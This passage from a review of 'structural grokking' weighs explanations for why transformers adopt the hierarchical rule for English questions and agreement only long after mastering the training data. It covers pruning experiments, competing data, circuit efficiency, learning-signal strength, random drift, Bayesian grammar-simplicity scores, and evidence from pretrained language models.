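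A subnetwork that scores 100% may therefore have only a weak influence on the whole network. The long wait could be the time this influence takes to outgrow the linear one. This would also help explain why accuracy swings so much in many runs, since a small change in the weights can reverse many answers at once when the two influences are almost equal.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes a similar sequence of events in a different task, where transformers learn to combine two facts, as in working out where someone's mother was born. To answer by reasoning, the network has to identify the mother first, then recall her birthplace. The networks developed this two-step route for familiar facts early in training, and gradually extended it to other facts during the later grokking phase.

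### Does pruning create the rules it finds?

The search for the hierarchical subnetwork may create the hierarchical rule instead of finding it in the network. It uses 100 examples that were not in the training data and that show this rule is correct, and it chooses among $2^{48}$ (about 280 trillion) combinations of heads.

The gates can't simply have memorised the answers. Choosing among four auxiliaries takes up to 2 bits, so storing the answers to 100 questions could take 200 bits, and the gates can store only 48. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), which also trains a mask on generalisation examples, similarly argues that such a mask learns little of the task by itself.

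But the search might still build a rule out of parts that the network used for something else. In the first of two checks, Ahuja and colleagues pruned networks with random weights, and all three searches failed. This test is fairly weak because a random network has learned nothing that a search could reuse.

The second check is much better because it uses trained networks. When the training data included 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, Ahuja and colleagues couldn't find a linear subnetwork. They tried 128 combinations of search settings, and the lowest score they reached on the novel questions was 25%, the same as guessing. They also couldn't find a hierarchical subnetwork when the 10,000 added examples fit only the linear rule.

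In that last case, some of the subnetworks found later in training did better on the novel questions but badly on familiar ones. A subnetwork that always fronted the second auxiliary would behave like this. A hierarchical subnetwork has to handle both kinds of question, so high generalisation accuracy is not enough to identify one.

These checks are good evidence that pruning can't extract just any rule the researchers choose. The network seems to develop the parts needed for both rules because the training data fit both.

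The 0% score is slightly harder to interpret because reversing the loss rewards any wrong answer. Three of the four auxiliaries are wrong, but only one of them follows the linear rule. The tense experiment avoids this problem because Ahuja and colleagues trained the gates on examples labelled according to the linear rule, after finding that reversing the loss made the search unstable. They again found both subnetworks.

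Pruning shows what some of the heads can do when the others are off, which may differ from what they do in the whole network. It doesn't show that the network contains two separate mechanisms, because the two subnetworks can share heads and pruning leaves most of the other weights in place.

Ahuja and colleagues found the same two subnetworks in networks with 4 or 16 heads per layer. In networks with one head per layer, both searches failed on average over five seeds, yet these networks scored about 70% on the novel questions, compared with 60% for those with four heads per layer. This result doesn't fit the subnetwork account, and Ahuja and colleagues don't explain it.

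Pruning may be too coarse a tool for these networks. Six heads allow only 64 combinations, and if one head contributes to both rules, no gate can separate them. Still, the single-head networks show that a network can often generalise hierarchically without two subnetworks that pruning can separate.

### Possible explanations for the delay

Ahuja and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear why hierarchical generalisation takes so long. Most of the possible explanations come from research on classic grokking, so they need some translation before we can apply them to grammar:

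| Explanation | What leads to the late switch | What should shorten the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Competing training data | sentences that favour different rules keep the network unstable | more uniform data |
| Circuit efficiency | weight decay favours the rule that needs smaller weights | stronger weight decay |
| Sparse and dense subnetworks | a few useful parts grow while the rest shrink | faster growth of the useful parts |
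| A weak learning signal | small remaining errors slowly redirect attention | a reward for attending to the right words |
| Random drift | chance | larger or noisier weight updates |

These explanations can overlap. For instance, the data could determine which rules compete, while weight decay determines how quickly one of them gains influence.

### Competing training data

Qin and colleagues give the only explanation developed specifically for structural grokking. They attribute the delay to competition between right-branching and centre-embedded sentences. They say that without this competition, a network learns one rule or the other immediately.

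Their experiments with different mixtures of sentences support part of this, because evenly mixed data produced more unstable runs. But total variation, which measures instability, doesn't measure delay. It is the same for a network that switches once at step 5,000 as for one that switches once at step 250,000, so a low value doesn't show that a network learned its rule immediately. Testing the claim would require comparing how long networks take to switch on each mixture.

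The competition is also difficult to remove entirely, because the 50,000 question examples are still right-branching even when all the copying examples are centre-embedded. The clearest evidence that competition matters is that Ahuja and colleagues' networks quickly settled on one rule when they were given extra examples that fit only that rule. However, those examples directly penalise the other rule, whereas Qin and colleagues' explanation is about sentences that fit both.

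The explanation also leaves open why the linear rule comes first. In Qin and colleagues' runs on the original data, every network at some stage scored 0% on the novel questions. If the two kinds of sentence were simply competing, we might expect some networks to start with the hierarchical rule.

### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain classic grokking by comparing how large a network's weights have to be for different solutions. A **circuit** is a mechanism inside a network that carries out some computation. With weight decay, training minimises

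$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \frac{\alpha}{2} \lVert \theta \rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert \theta \rVert$ is the norm of the weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of weight decay. The first term rewards a network for being more confident in correct answers, which usually requires larger weights. The second penalises large weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces a lot of confidence with small weights.

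On this account, grokking needs three things:

1. The network can fit the training data with a memorising circuit or a generalising one.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient.
3. The network learns the generalising circuit more slowly.

The network memorises the examples first because memorising is quicker to learn. Training can then reduce the loss further by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one. Varma and colleagues simulated this with two lookup tables, one for each circuit, whose strengths could change. The simulation reproduced the delay when both circuits were present and the generalising one was more efficient but slower to develop. The delay disappeared when both circuits developed at the same speed, and the generalising circuit never took over when it was less efficient.

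The theory also made a new prediction. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, while a general rule covers new examples without larger weights, so there should be a critical amount of data below which memorising is more efficient. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the complete table for addition modulo 113, then continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, the networks lost their ability to generalise. The threshold was almost the same for every strength of weight decay, as the theory predicted.

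Varma and colleagues also trained 200 networks on amounts of data slightly above the estimated threshold. At least six ended up with intermediate accuracy, and others stayed there for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully. This is impressive evidence for the theory in modular arithmetic, because the researchers had predicted that both effects might occur before they looked for either one.

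It is much less clear that the theory explains structural grokking. Unlike memorisation, the linear rule handles every new ambiguous question without extra weights, so adding data shouldn't make it less efficient. The hierarchical rule would need some other advantage. Perhaps the network already tracks phrases to predict the statement, and can reuse that work when it forms the question.

Weight decay also doesn't seem to be necessary. Ahuja et al. and Qin et al. both trained with Adam, which has no weight decay by default, and still saw the delay. Varma et al. acknowledge that classic grokking can happen without weight decay too. They suggest that ordinary training may also favour efficient circuits, adding to the effect of weight decay. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test.

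Weight sizes offer little support either. In the simulation, the total norm fell as the generalising circuit took over, but Murty and colleagues found that norms grew during training at every depth.

In the closest test of how weight decay affects the choice between competing rules, Li and colleagues trained classifiers on strings of brackets that fit both a counting rule and a nesting rule, using three levels of weight decay. Weight decay made two-layer networks more likely to follow the nesting rule, but made one- and three-layer networks more likely to follow the counting rule. So weight decay doesn't seem to always favour the hierarchical rule, and the more efficient rule may depend on the network's depth. These results don't cover how long the networks took to learn their rule.

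### Sparse and dense subnetworks

A related explanation describes grokking as a competition between a large group of neurons and a small one. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons on lists of 40 numbers, each either 1 or −1. The correct answer was the product of three of the numbers, always in the same positions, and the network had to learn which positions mattered.

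To see how many neurons the network was using, the researchers removed as many as they could without changing its predictions, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights. When the network began to generalise, the number of neurons it needed fell by orders of magnitude. In five runs, the final subnetworks had six or eight neurons. The weights of these neurons started to grow rapidly shortly before the network began to generalise, while those of most other neurons shrank towards zero.

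Their work inspired the pruning experiments on grammar, but the results differ. Ahuja and colleagues could still find a linear subnetwork at the end of training, whereas the heads behind the linear rule should have faded away if structural grokking worked the same way.

Weight decay might explain the difference. Merrill and colleagues credit it with shrinking unneeded neurons, and the grammar networks were probably trained without it. Li and colleagues found something similar in their bracket classifiers. Some one-layer networks judged each test string by whether it began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, where their accuracy was at least 99%, because it would have misjudged half of the invalid ones.

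Li and colleagues suspect that this behaviour comes from a **vestigial circuit**, a mechanism that was useful early in training and that the network later suppressed only on familiar inputs. Among the one-layer networks, only those trained without weight decay showed it. The linear subnetwork might be a similar leftover. Repeating the pruning on networks trained with different amounts of weight decay would test this.

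More recent work has extended the results on sparsity, but only in arithmetic. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) examines a deeper network at four points in training and finds that the network's internal structure becomes simpler as it starts to generalise. The network's representations of numbers also come to depend on a few periodic patterns.

Merrill and colleagues also found that classic grokking can involve replacing one rule with another. They trained a small transformer on modular addition, where the order of the numbers doesn't matter. Before grokking, its accuracy on held-out sums was about what it would get by swapping the two numbers and recalling the answer from training. There was no such early accuracy on division, where the order matters. So the addition network already had a partial rule before it generalised, a little like a grammar network that follows the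 linear rule.

### A weak learning signal

Hidajat and colleagues attribute the delay in classic grokking mainly to a plateau in the training of the attention heads. They prove that, on the task they study, a single-layer transformer can generalise perfectly only if its attention concentrates on the informative parts of the input. But the feedforward part of the network can memorise the training examples first, which leaves little training error to drive attention towards those parts.

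The linear rule could have the same effect on questions. When a network gives probability $p$ to the correct word, training pushes that word's score up with strength $1-p$. If the network guesses evenly among four auxiliaries, $p = 0.25$ and the push is 0.75. If it gives the correct auxiliary a probability of 0.999, the push is 0.001, which is 750 times weaker. Once the linear rule works on the training questions, they therefore give the network almost no push towards finding the main clause's auxiliary.

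This could explain why the hierarchical rule gains influence so slowly, but not why it keeps gaining, since the small training signal that remains could strengthen either rule. The hierarchical rule may keep gaining because the network is also trained to predict the statements, which still rewards it for tracking phrases.

Hidajat and colleagues tested their explanation by adding a loss term that steers attention, and found that it could speed up grokking or prevent it. They also compared networks with matching weight norms, to check that the effect didn't come from the size of the weights. Nobody seems to have tried the same experiment on the question task. Tree regularisation, a somewhat similar method, shortened the delay before generalisation more than tenfold, but it also gave the network information about the correct syntax trees.

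### Random drift

Ahuja and colleagues summarise the last explanation, a conjecture by Beren Millidge about networks with many more weights than they need. Such a network can fit the training data equally well with a huge number of different weight settings. Because each training step uses only a few examples, the weights keep moving slightly at random, and they drift among these settings until they happen to reach one that generalises. This explanation doesn't require anything to favour the hierarchical rule during the wait.

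This fits several features of structural grokking. The loss is flat, different seeds switch at very different times, and networks that have started to follow the hierarchical rule can stop following it. Other explanations account less well for these reversals, unless the two rules are closely matched.

In the simplest version of drift, a network is equally likely to switch at any step, so the number that haven't switched should fall by the same proportion in each period. If half the networks switch in the first 100,000 steps, a quarter should remain unswitched after 200,000 steps and an eighth after 300,000. This would be easy to check with 50 seeds, although networks that switch back would complicate the count.

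But drift alone doesn't explain why networks trained mostly on centre-embedded sentences usually end up with the hierarchical rule. Drift would usually lead there only if most of the weight settings that fit those data followed that rule, and we would still need to know why they did.

The flat loss is also weaker evidence for drift than it seems. Better agreement in centre-embedded statements would barely lower the average, so the loss could still be falling slowly as the network gets better at tracking phrases. Measuring the loss separately on the main auxiliary of these statements would help to test this. If this loss kept falling before the network generalised, the network would still be learning something useful about phrase structure, and chance would not fully explain the delay.

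## Why would a transformer prefer the hierarchical rule?

The explanations for the delay mostly don't explain why the model switches to the hierarchical rule in particular. Neural networks are often thought to have a **simplicity bias**, a tendency to learn simple solutions, which would explain why they generalise instead of memorising. But this bias would seem to favour the linear rule, because "front the first auxiliary" looks simpler than the hierarchical rule, "front the main clause's auxiliary". Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, point out that the linear rule only needs the order of the words, while the hierarchical rule requires a learner to assume that sentences contain phrases, which it can't observe.

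Ahuja and colleagues reply that the comparison should be between descriptions of whole sentences, rather than single rules. A language model has to predict every word, so it must learn such a description, and a hierarchical one can be simpler. This would also explain why language modelling was the only one of their five objectives that consistently produced the hierarchical rule.

### Why a hierarchical grammar can be shorter

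A context-free grammar builds sentences out of phrases, while a **regular grammar** generates a sentence one word at a time, from left to right. Each rule of a regular grammar has the form $A \to bC$, which means "produce the word $b$, then continue from $C$". The symbol $C$ has to encode everything about the sentence so far that affects what can come next.

Consider the relative clause in these two sentences:

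- The newt who sees the yak swims.
- The zebra admires the newt who sees the yak.

A context-free grammar can define the relative clause "who sees the yak" once and attach it to any noun. A regular grammar needs two copies of the clause's rules, one for when it follows the subject and a main verb must come next, and one for when it follows the object and the sentence must end.

Ahuja and colleagues wrote grammars of both kinds for their simple agreement task. In the context-free grammar, each verb agrees with its subject, as the hierarchical rule requires. In the regular grammar, it agrees with the most recent noun, as the linear rule requires. The grammars generate sentence types, which are sequences of word categories, instead of actual words:

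| | Sentence types generated | Context-free grammar | Regular grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without relative clauses | 18 | 15 symbols, 21 rules | 14 symbols, 22 rules |
| With relative clauses | 180 | 25 symbols, 38 rules | 41 symbols, 63 rules |

Without relative clauses, the two grammars are about the same size. With them, the regular grammar needs 25 more rules.

### Weighing simplicity against fit

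The shortest grammar isn't always the best, since a very short one could simply allow any words in any order. Perfors and colleagues therefore weigh a grammar's simplicity against how well it fits the data, using Bayes' rule:

$$\underbrace{p(G \mid D)}_{\text{posterior}} \;\propto\; \underbrace{p(G)}_{\text{prior}} \times \underbrace{p(D \mid G)}_{\text{likelihood}}$$

Here $G$ is the grammar and $D$ is the data. The **prior** is the probability of arriving at the grammar through a series of random choices, so a grammar that takes more choices to write down has a lower prior. The logarithm of the prior that Ahuja and colleagues use adds up the cost of these choices:

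$$\ln p(G) = \ln p(n) + \sum_{k=1}^{n} \Bigl[ \ln p(m_k) + \ln p(q_k) + \sum_{i=1}^{m_k} \ln p(r_{k,i}) \Bigr]$$

Here $n$ is the number of symbols, $m_k$ is the number of rules for symbol $k$, $q_k$ contains the probabilities of those rules, and $r_{k,i}$ is what rule $i$ produces. The probability of having $n$ symbols is $0.5^n$, so each extra symbol halves it. Each rule also lowers the grammar's probability. In a context-free grammar with 25 symbols, a rule that combines two phrases has a probability of $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{25^2}$, or 1 in 1,250.

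The **likelihood** is the probability that the grammar would generate the observed sentence types. A grammar that allows many other sentences leaves less probability for the observed ones, so it fits them less well.

Perfors and colleagues applied this method to the poverty of the stimulus. Their ideal learner could represent both kinds of grammar and had no initial preference for either. Given speech addressed to children, it favoured a hierarchical grammar after as little as a few hours of conversation. That grammar generated questions like "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" and not "Is the boy who smiling is happy?". The data contained no direct evidence about such questions, but the rest of the language provided evidence for phrases. Perfors and colleagues claim only that a learner could learn this way without innate knowledge that language is hierarchical, not that children do.

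### The published scores

Ahuja and colleagues scored their grammars on ambiguous data, the sentence types that both the context-free and the regular grammar generate. There are 120 such types for the large grammars and 12 for the small ones. They also scored two extreme grammars. A **flat grammar** lists every training sentence type as a separate rule, which amounts to memorising the data. A **one-state grammar** allows any category of word to follow any other.

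The scores are natural logarithms, so the prior and the likelihood add up to the posterior, and the number closest to zero is the best:

| Grammar, 120 types | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | −367 | −639 | **−1006** |
| Regular | −619 | −616 | −1235 |
| One-state | −58 | −2297 | −2355 |
| Flat | −4567 | −574 | −5141 |

On the 120 types, the context-free grammar scores 252 better than the regular one on the prior and only 23 worse on the likelihood. The average penalty per rule is almost the same for both grammars (9.7 and 9.8), so the context-free grammar's advantage comes from having fewer rules.

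The flat grammar fits as well as any grammar can. It gives each of the 120 types a probability of 1/120, for a log-likelihood of $120 \ln(1/120) \approx -574$. But its prior is extremely low because it writes out every type separately. The one-state grammar is very short, so its prior is high, but it fits poorly, giving a typical training type a probability of only about 1 in 200 million.

With 12 types, there is too little data to justify a detailed grammar, and the one-state grammar wins:

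| Grammar, 12 types | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-state | −51 | −121 | **−172** |
| Context-free | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| Regular | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| Flat | −281 | −30 | −311 |

According to Ahuja and colleagues, Perfors and colleagues also found that one-state grammars often win on small corpora.

The choice of prior is somewhat arbitrary, so Ahuja and colleagues tried 49 combinations of settings for how strongly it penalises extra symbols and rules. In all 49, the context-free grammar scored higher than the regular one on the 120 types, and the one-state grammar scored higher than the context-free one on the 12 types.

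### Do transformers agree with the scores?

Ahuja and colleagues compared these scores with their transformers' performance. Transformers trained on the 120 types scored close to 100% on novel sentences, while those trained on the 12 types scored about 50%. The transformers trained on the 120 types also gave higher probabilities to sentences that only the hierarchical grammar generates than to sentences that only the linear one generates, while those trained on the 12 types gave similar probabilities to both. So the transformers learned the hierarchical rule only when the hierarchical grammar had the best score.

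Networks trained on the 12 types did not prefer the hierarchical rule at any depth tested. Two-layer networks preferred the linear rule, scoring about 0%, and only networks with more than four layers scored near 50%. A grammar's posterior depends on the data and not on the network, so it cannot explain the difference between depths.

The match on the 12 types is also weaker than it looks. Ahuja and colleagues first describe their method as choosing between the context-free grammar and the regular one, then checking whether the transformer follows the chosen grammar's rule. On the 12 types, the context-free grammar beats the regular one by 17, so this method would wrongly predict the hierarchical rule. The prediction is right only because they added the one-state grammar.

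But the one-state grammar is a strange model of a trained transformer, because its choice between "swim" and "swims" doesn't depend on any noun, so it would make agreement errors even in familiar sentences. When Qin and colleagues trained networks on very few syntax trees, the networks memorised sentence patterns, which is more like the flat grammar, the one with the worst score on the 12 types.

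The comparison uses only two datasets, so other differences between them could explain the result, such as the relative clauses that appear only in the 120 types. Neither dataset tests the theory's most distinctive prediction, that transformers should learn the linear rule when a grammar with that rule has the best score.

### Shortening the grammars

A grammar written by hand can be longer than it needs to be. Ahuja and colleagues therefore ran a search that repeatedly merges two symbols into one, choosing the merge that improves the posterior most, until no merge helps. The search found these posteriors:

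| Grammar | 120 types, by hand | 120 types, shortened | 12 types, by hand | 12 types, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | −1006 | −984 | −203 | −155 |
| Regular | −1235 | −1051 | −220 | −159 |

On the 120 types, the context-free grammar's lead shrinks from 229 to 67, so most of the original lead came from an unnecessarily long regular grammar. The search is also greedy, so it may have missed a better regular grammar.

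Ahuja and colleagues' table gives the shortened context-free grammar a higher posterior than the regular one on the 120 types (−984 against −1051), and their test of different priors also puts it ahead. In the appendix they write that its posterior is *lower*, but this appears to be a slip, since it would contradict their own conclusion.

On the 12 types, both shortened grammars beat the one-state grammar's −172, so the one-state grammar does better than only the grammars written by hand. But the shortened context-free grammar no longer strictly follows the hierarchical rule, because it also generates sentences that fit only the linear rule. It arguably explains the transformers' 50% better than the one-state grammar does, because it allows both kinds of sentence and so doesn't clearly favour either rule.

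### Two problems with the comparison

The scores count each sentence type once, however often it appears in training. Ahuja and colleagues follow Perfors and colleagues in doing this, to focus on sentence structure instead of word frequencies. But a transformer's training loss counts every sentence, and 50,000 sentences from 120 types contain each type about 400 times on average.

Repeating every type equally multiplies the likelihood scores and leaves the priors unchanged, so fit becomes more important than simplicity. Among the grammars written by hand, the order changes quickly:

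- On the 12 types, counting each type twice gives the context-free grammar −237 and the one-state grammar −293. The context-free grammar would now win, although the transformers showed no preference for its rule.
- On the 120 types, the regular grammar would overtake the context-free one after about 11 repetitions, and the flat grammar would overtake both after about 94.

An ideal learner that treated all 50,000 sentences as separate evidence would therefore memorise the list of types. Counting each type once may still be right, since a learner has little reason to treat the four-hundredth example of a familiar pattern as new evidence. But applying the theory to transformers requires some reason to think that they discount repetition too.

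The results of Qin and colleagues suggest that transformers don't completely discount how often each sentence type occurs. On the question task, networks usually learned the linear rule when 1% of the copying examples were centre-embedded, and were much more likely to learn the hierarchical rule when 90% were. If both mixtures contain the same sentence types, a method that counts each type once scores them equally.

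The comparison also changes both the use of phrases and the agreement rule at once. Only the context-free grammar uses phrases, and it makes verbs agree with their subjects, while the regular grammar makes them agree with the most recent noun. A context-free grammar could instead build phrases but give each noun phrase the number of its last noun. It would treat "my zebra by the yaks" as plural and so follow the linear rule.

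Such a grammar could also reuse its phrases, so it might not be much longer than the hierarchical one. The published scores are good evidence that describing these sentences with phrases is simpler than describing them word by word, but weaker evidence that agreement with the subject is simpler than agreement with the nearest noun. The generalisation test measures which of these two agreement rules the model follows.

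### What the account leaves unexplained

Ahuja and colleagues describe their result as a correlation between what transformers learn and what an ideal learner would choose. They don't claim that the networks contain these grammars or compare them. They do mention Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), who found that transformers trained on sentences from a context-free grammar came to represent that grammar internally. This finding makes the account more plausible, but it doesn't show that training favours a grammar because it is simple.

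The analysis also covers only simple agreement. Question formation and tense inflection pair one sentence with another, so scoring them would require grammars that generate both sentences together. Perfors and colleagues likewise studied which sentences a language allows rather than how to turn a statement into a question. So nobody has yet calculated whether the hierarchical rule is simpler on the question task, which provides most of the evidence for structural grokking.

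Qin and colleagues object that the Bayesian account doesn't explain why the hierarchical rule arrives late or why different seeds give different results. They propose that the training data determine which rule a simplicity bias favours. This is partly compatible with the Bayesian account, in which the best grammar also depends on the data.

The objection about the delay is hard to answer. An ideal learner can switch from a one-state grammar to a context-free one as evidence accumulates. But a transformer trained on the 120 types has seen each type about 67 times on average after 1,000 of its 200,000 training steps, so it has practically all the relevant evidence almost from the start. The account might describe where training ends up, while something else, such as the weak learning signal that remains once the linear rule works, determines how long it takes.

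The account also has trouble explaining the variation between seeds, since the posterior is the same for every seed. If each run picked a grammar at random in proportion to its posterior, practically every run would pick the hierarchical one, because even the reduced lead of 67 corresponds to odds of about $10^{29}$ to 1. That fits simple agreement, where the networks trained on 120 types averaged close to 100%. The odds could be much closer on English questions and tense inflection, where many runs fail, but the account would still not explain why single runs swing back and forth between the two rules.

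## Is there delayed hierarchical generalisation in models trained on natural language?

Models trained on enough ordinary text prefer the hierarchical rule for English questions and passives. There is much weaker evidence that this preference appears long after in-domain performance has levelled off.

### Pretrained models on the question test

The four pretrained models in *Coloring the Blank Slate* learned the question and passive tasks through **fine-tuning**, a second stage of training on the usual ambiguous examples. T5 and BART are English models, and mT5 and mBART are their multilingual versions. On the generalisation examples, they moved the right auxiliary or noun this often:

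| Model | English questions | German questions | English passives | German passives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 87% | – | 100% | – |
| mT5 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BART | 96% | – | 100% | – |
| mBART | 59% | 82% | 80% | 98% |

At least one of these models, mT5, showed no delay in generalising hierarchically. All four models learned the familiar sentence types within the first 500 fine-tuning steps, and each score is an average over about 15 checkpoints. A model that scored 0% at even one checkpoint couldn't average more than 93%. mT5's average was higher, so it must have mostly followed the hierarchical rule from the first checkpoint onwards. Its preference for that rule came from pretraining, but we can't tell from these scores when during pretraining it appeared.

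The pretraining text might have contained examples showing which rule was correct. To check, the researchers searched 118 million English sentences from mT5's training text for statements next to their matching questions. They found 13 such pairs, all of which fitted both rules. They estimated that mT5's English pretraining included only about two pairs that could distinguish between the rules.

However, a language model can learn from a question without seeing the matching statement. For example, "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" shows that the auxiliary in a relative clause stays in place. By the paper's estimate, mT5 processed about 3.8 billion English sentences. If one in 10,000 were a question like this, the training data would have included about 380,000 of them.

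### How much text, and what kind?

Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, studied which features of a model and its pretraining text produce a preference for hierarchical generalisation. They first compared versions of T5 trained on about 34 billion words of web text. Adding parameters by adding layers raised the share of fully correct outputs much more than adding them by widening the network.

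They then pretrained their own models, either on 5 million words of speech addressed to children or on 10 million words of Wikipedia. After fine-tuning on ambiguous questions, the models fronted the right auxiliary in this share of the novel ones:

| Layers in the encoder, and again in the decoder | Child-directed speech | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 8% |
| 4 | 58% | 35% |
| 8 | 73% | 46% |
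| 16 | 70% | 48% |

Accuracy rises with depth and then levels off, without the sharp decline that Murty and colleagues found in deep networks. It peaks more clearly with width. In eight-layer models, increasing the width from the best value to the largest lowered accuracy from 73% to 57% for child-directed speech and from 46% to 26% for Wikipedia. So when training text is scarce, having too many parameters may reduce accuracy more than having too many layers.

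The models also needed only 5 million words of child-directed speech to get well above 50%, compared with 100 million words of web text or simplified Wikipedia and a billion words of ordinary Wikipedia.

These comparisons are less precise than they look, because Mueller and Linzen pretrained each model only once and their five seeds cover only the fine-tuning. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 27% with ten times as much Wikipedia text may therefore partly reflect chance differences between pretraining runs. Mueller and Linzen also trained for 130,000 steps because that gave the best results for child-directed speech, and used the same number for Wikipedia, which may have needed a different one.

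In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) reached a much less favourable conclusion about child-directed speech. They trained four-layer transformers and two-layer recurrent networks on about 8.5 million words of it, with ten seeds each. The networks predicted such text well, beating a strong baseline that uses only the previous four words.

The researchers then took statements such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try" and made six questions from each. Each question copied one of the two auxiliaries to the front, then deleted the first auxiliary ("has"), the main one ("did") or neither from its original position. Two of the six questions front the main auxiliary and leave the other in place, so a random choice would pick one of these 33% of the time. The transformers preferred one of them only 27% of the time, and the recurrent networks 26%.

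Both types of network most often preferred questions like "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which front the first auxiliary but delete the main one. A network that relies on short runs of words could easily favour such a question, because "has seen a boy try" is grammatical.

In a second experiment, the networks learned to turn statements into questions from 10,870 pairs taken from real conversations. They nearly always began familiar kinds of question correctly, but when the linear and hierarchical rules gave different answers, they followed the linear rule more often. Training them first to predict words in the whole collection of conversations helped the recurrent networks slightly and made the transformers worse. For some pairs of auxiliaries, the networks usually moved the same word to the front regardless of its position, so they were following neither rule.

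The fine-tuning data may explain much of the disagreement between the two papers. Mueller and Linzen's artificial examples included centre-embedded sentences to copy, which networks trained from scratch seem to need in order to learn the hierarchical rule for questions. Yedetore and colleagues had no copying examples. But this kind of fine-tuning data isn't enough, since the two-layer model pretrained on Wikipedia scored only 8%. The two papers also used different architectures and pretraining objectives.

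Later work, such as *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025), gives little reason to think that child-directed speech is especially helpful. Yang and colleagues, whose models barely beat chance on questions, also tested three other constructions. Across all the constructions, models did better than chance after as few as 10 million words but learned less efficiently than children. Building in biases inspired by human cognition improved general grammar scores but did not consistently help on these constructions.

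### Removing the decisive sentences from natural text

Yamaguchi and colleagues came closest to repeating the ambiguous-data experiment with natural text. They removed Wikipedia sentences in which a noun comes between a subject and its verb, and those with deeply nested clauses. English models trained only on the remaining text did little better than chance on subject-verb agreement.

This result doesn't show that natural text fails to encourage hierarchical rules. The filter removes sentences that show which agreement rule is correct, but it also removes centre-embedded sentences in which both rules give the same answer. Networks trained on the artificial data learned the hierarchical rule largely because of sentences like these.

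They also tested whether a preference learned in one language carries over to another. Seeing decisive sentences in the first stage of training raised later accuracy on English agreement by 5.5 percentage points when the first language was English, but by only 1.7 for German, 1.0 for Russian and 0.5 for Japanese. Even English-to-English transfer failed when the same words had different token IDs in the two stages. Transfer therefore seems to depend on shared vocabulary.

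mT5 had shown much stronger transfer in *Coloring the Blank Slate*. After fine-tuning on English questions and German copying examples, it almost always fronted the main auxiliary in the decisive German questions, although it almost never deleted it from its old position. But mT5 had already learned from large amounts of both languages during pretraining, so it didn't have to carry a rule into a new language.

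### When does grammar appear during pretraining?

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* trained BERT, a 12-layer masked language model, on books and Wikipedia, and tracked whether its attention heads focused on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. It also tested the model on BLiMP, a collection of pairs of slightly different sentences, only one of which is grammatical.

Between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, attention to grammatically related words jumped, and BLiMP accuracy began to rise soon afterwards. Suppressing this attention throughout training lowered BLiMP accuracy at step 100,000 from 74% to 67%. This is good evidence that grammatical ability depends partly on an internal structure that appears suddenly.

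But it isn't structural grokking, because in-domain performance hadn't levelled off when the jump came, and the training loss was falling steeply. The experiment also didn't test whether the model had previously followed a linear rule. However, suppressing syntactic attention for only the first 3,000 steps slightly improved the loss at step 100,000, which is some sign of competition between strategies.

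Models that predict the next word show a similar sequence. According to *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025), syntactic attention in Pythia models jumped after about 512 million tokens, and BLiMP accuracy rose immediately afterwards. In GPT-2, BLiMP accuracy briefly stopped rising between 32 and 64 million tokens, then rose again.

These changes come early in training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that a Pythia model with a billion parameters went from near chance to above 90% on subject–verb agreement between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. Training continued to 286 billion tokens, so this improvement happened within about the first 1.4% of the run. The model was very likely still improving on ordinary text at that point.

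Some measures of grammar improve gradually rather than suddenly, and at least one gets worse later in training. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), probes for syntax improved gradually over pretraining, while simpler features that depend on single words appeared suddenly. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) tracked a small GPT-2 over 10 billion tokens of web text and found that accuracy on one BLiMP test of where reflexives such as "himself" can appear rose early and then gradually fell.

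*Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) reports a result closer to structural grokking. One measure of in-domain performance, the total probability a model gave to grammatically possible next words, levelled off at around step 4,000, but probes recovered the sentences' tree structure much better later in training. However, an artificial grammar generated the text, and a probe can't show which rule the model would follow on an ambiguous construction.

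### Reports of grokking in pretraining

Muckatira and colleagues looked for delayed generalisation by dividing BLiMP examples according to what the model had seen. For "Paula references Robert", whose ungrammatical partner is "Paula reference Robert", the critical phrase is "Paula references" or "Paula reference". If either phrase occurred in the training text, the example counted as exposed. They then measured the lag

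$$\Delta t = t_{\text{unexposed}} - t_{\text{exposed}},$$

where each $t$ is the first checkpoint at which accuracy on that group reaches 80%.

They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps on web text. In the 60-million-parameter model, unexposed examples lagged by 100 to 900 steps, depending on the phenomenon and the seed. Randomly dividing the examples into groups of the same sizes usually produced shorter lags, so the lags are probably not due to chance.

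Word frequency could still explain part of the lag. A phrase made of common words is more likely to occur in the training text, and models learn common words sooner. The exposure measure strengthens this concern because it counts phrases that appear at any point in the run, even after the model has learned to choose the correct sentence. It also counts an example as exposed when the ungrammatical phrase occurred but the grammatical one did not.

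Even if exposure causes the lag, it resembles classic grokking more than structural grokking, because the lag is between phrases the model has seen and phrases it hasn't. In "Paula references Robert", the subject is next to the verb, so the linear and hierarchical rules agree. The training loss was also still falling smoothly throughout.

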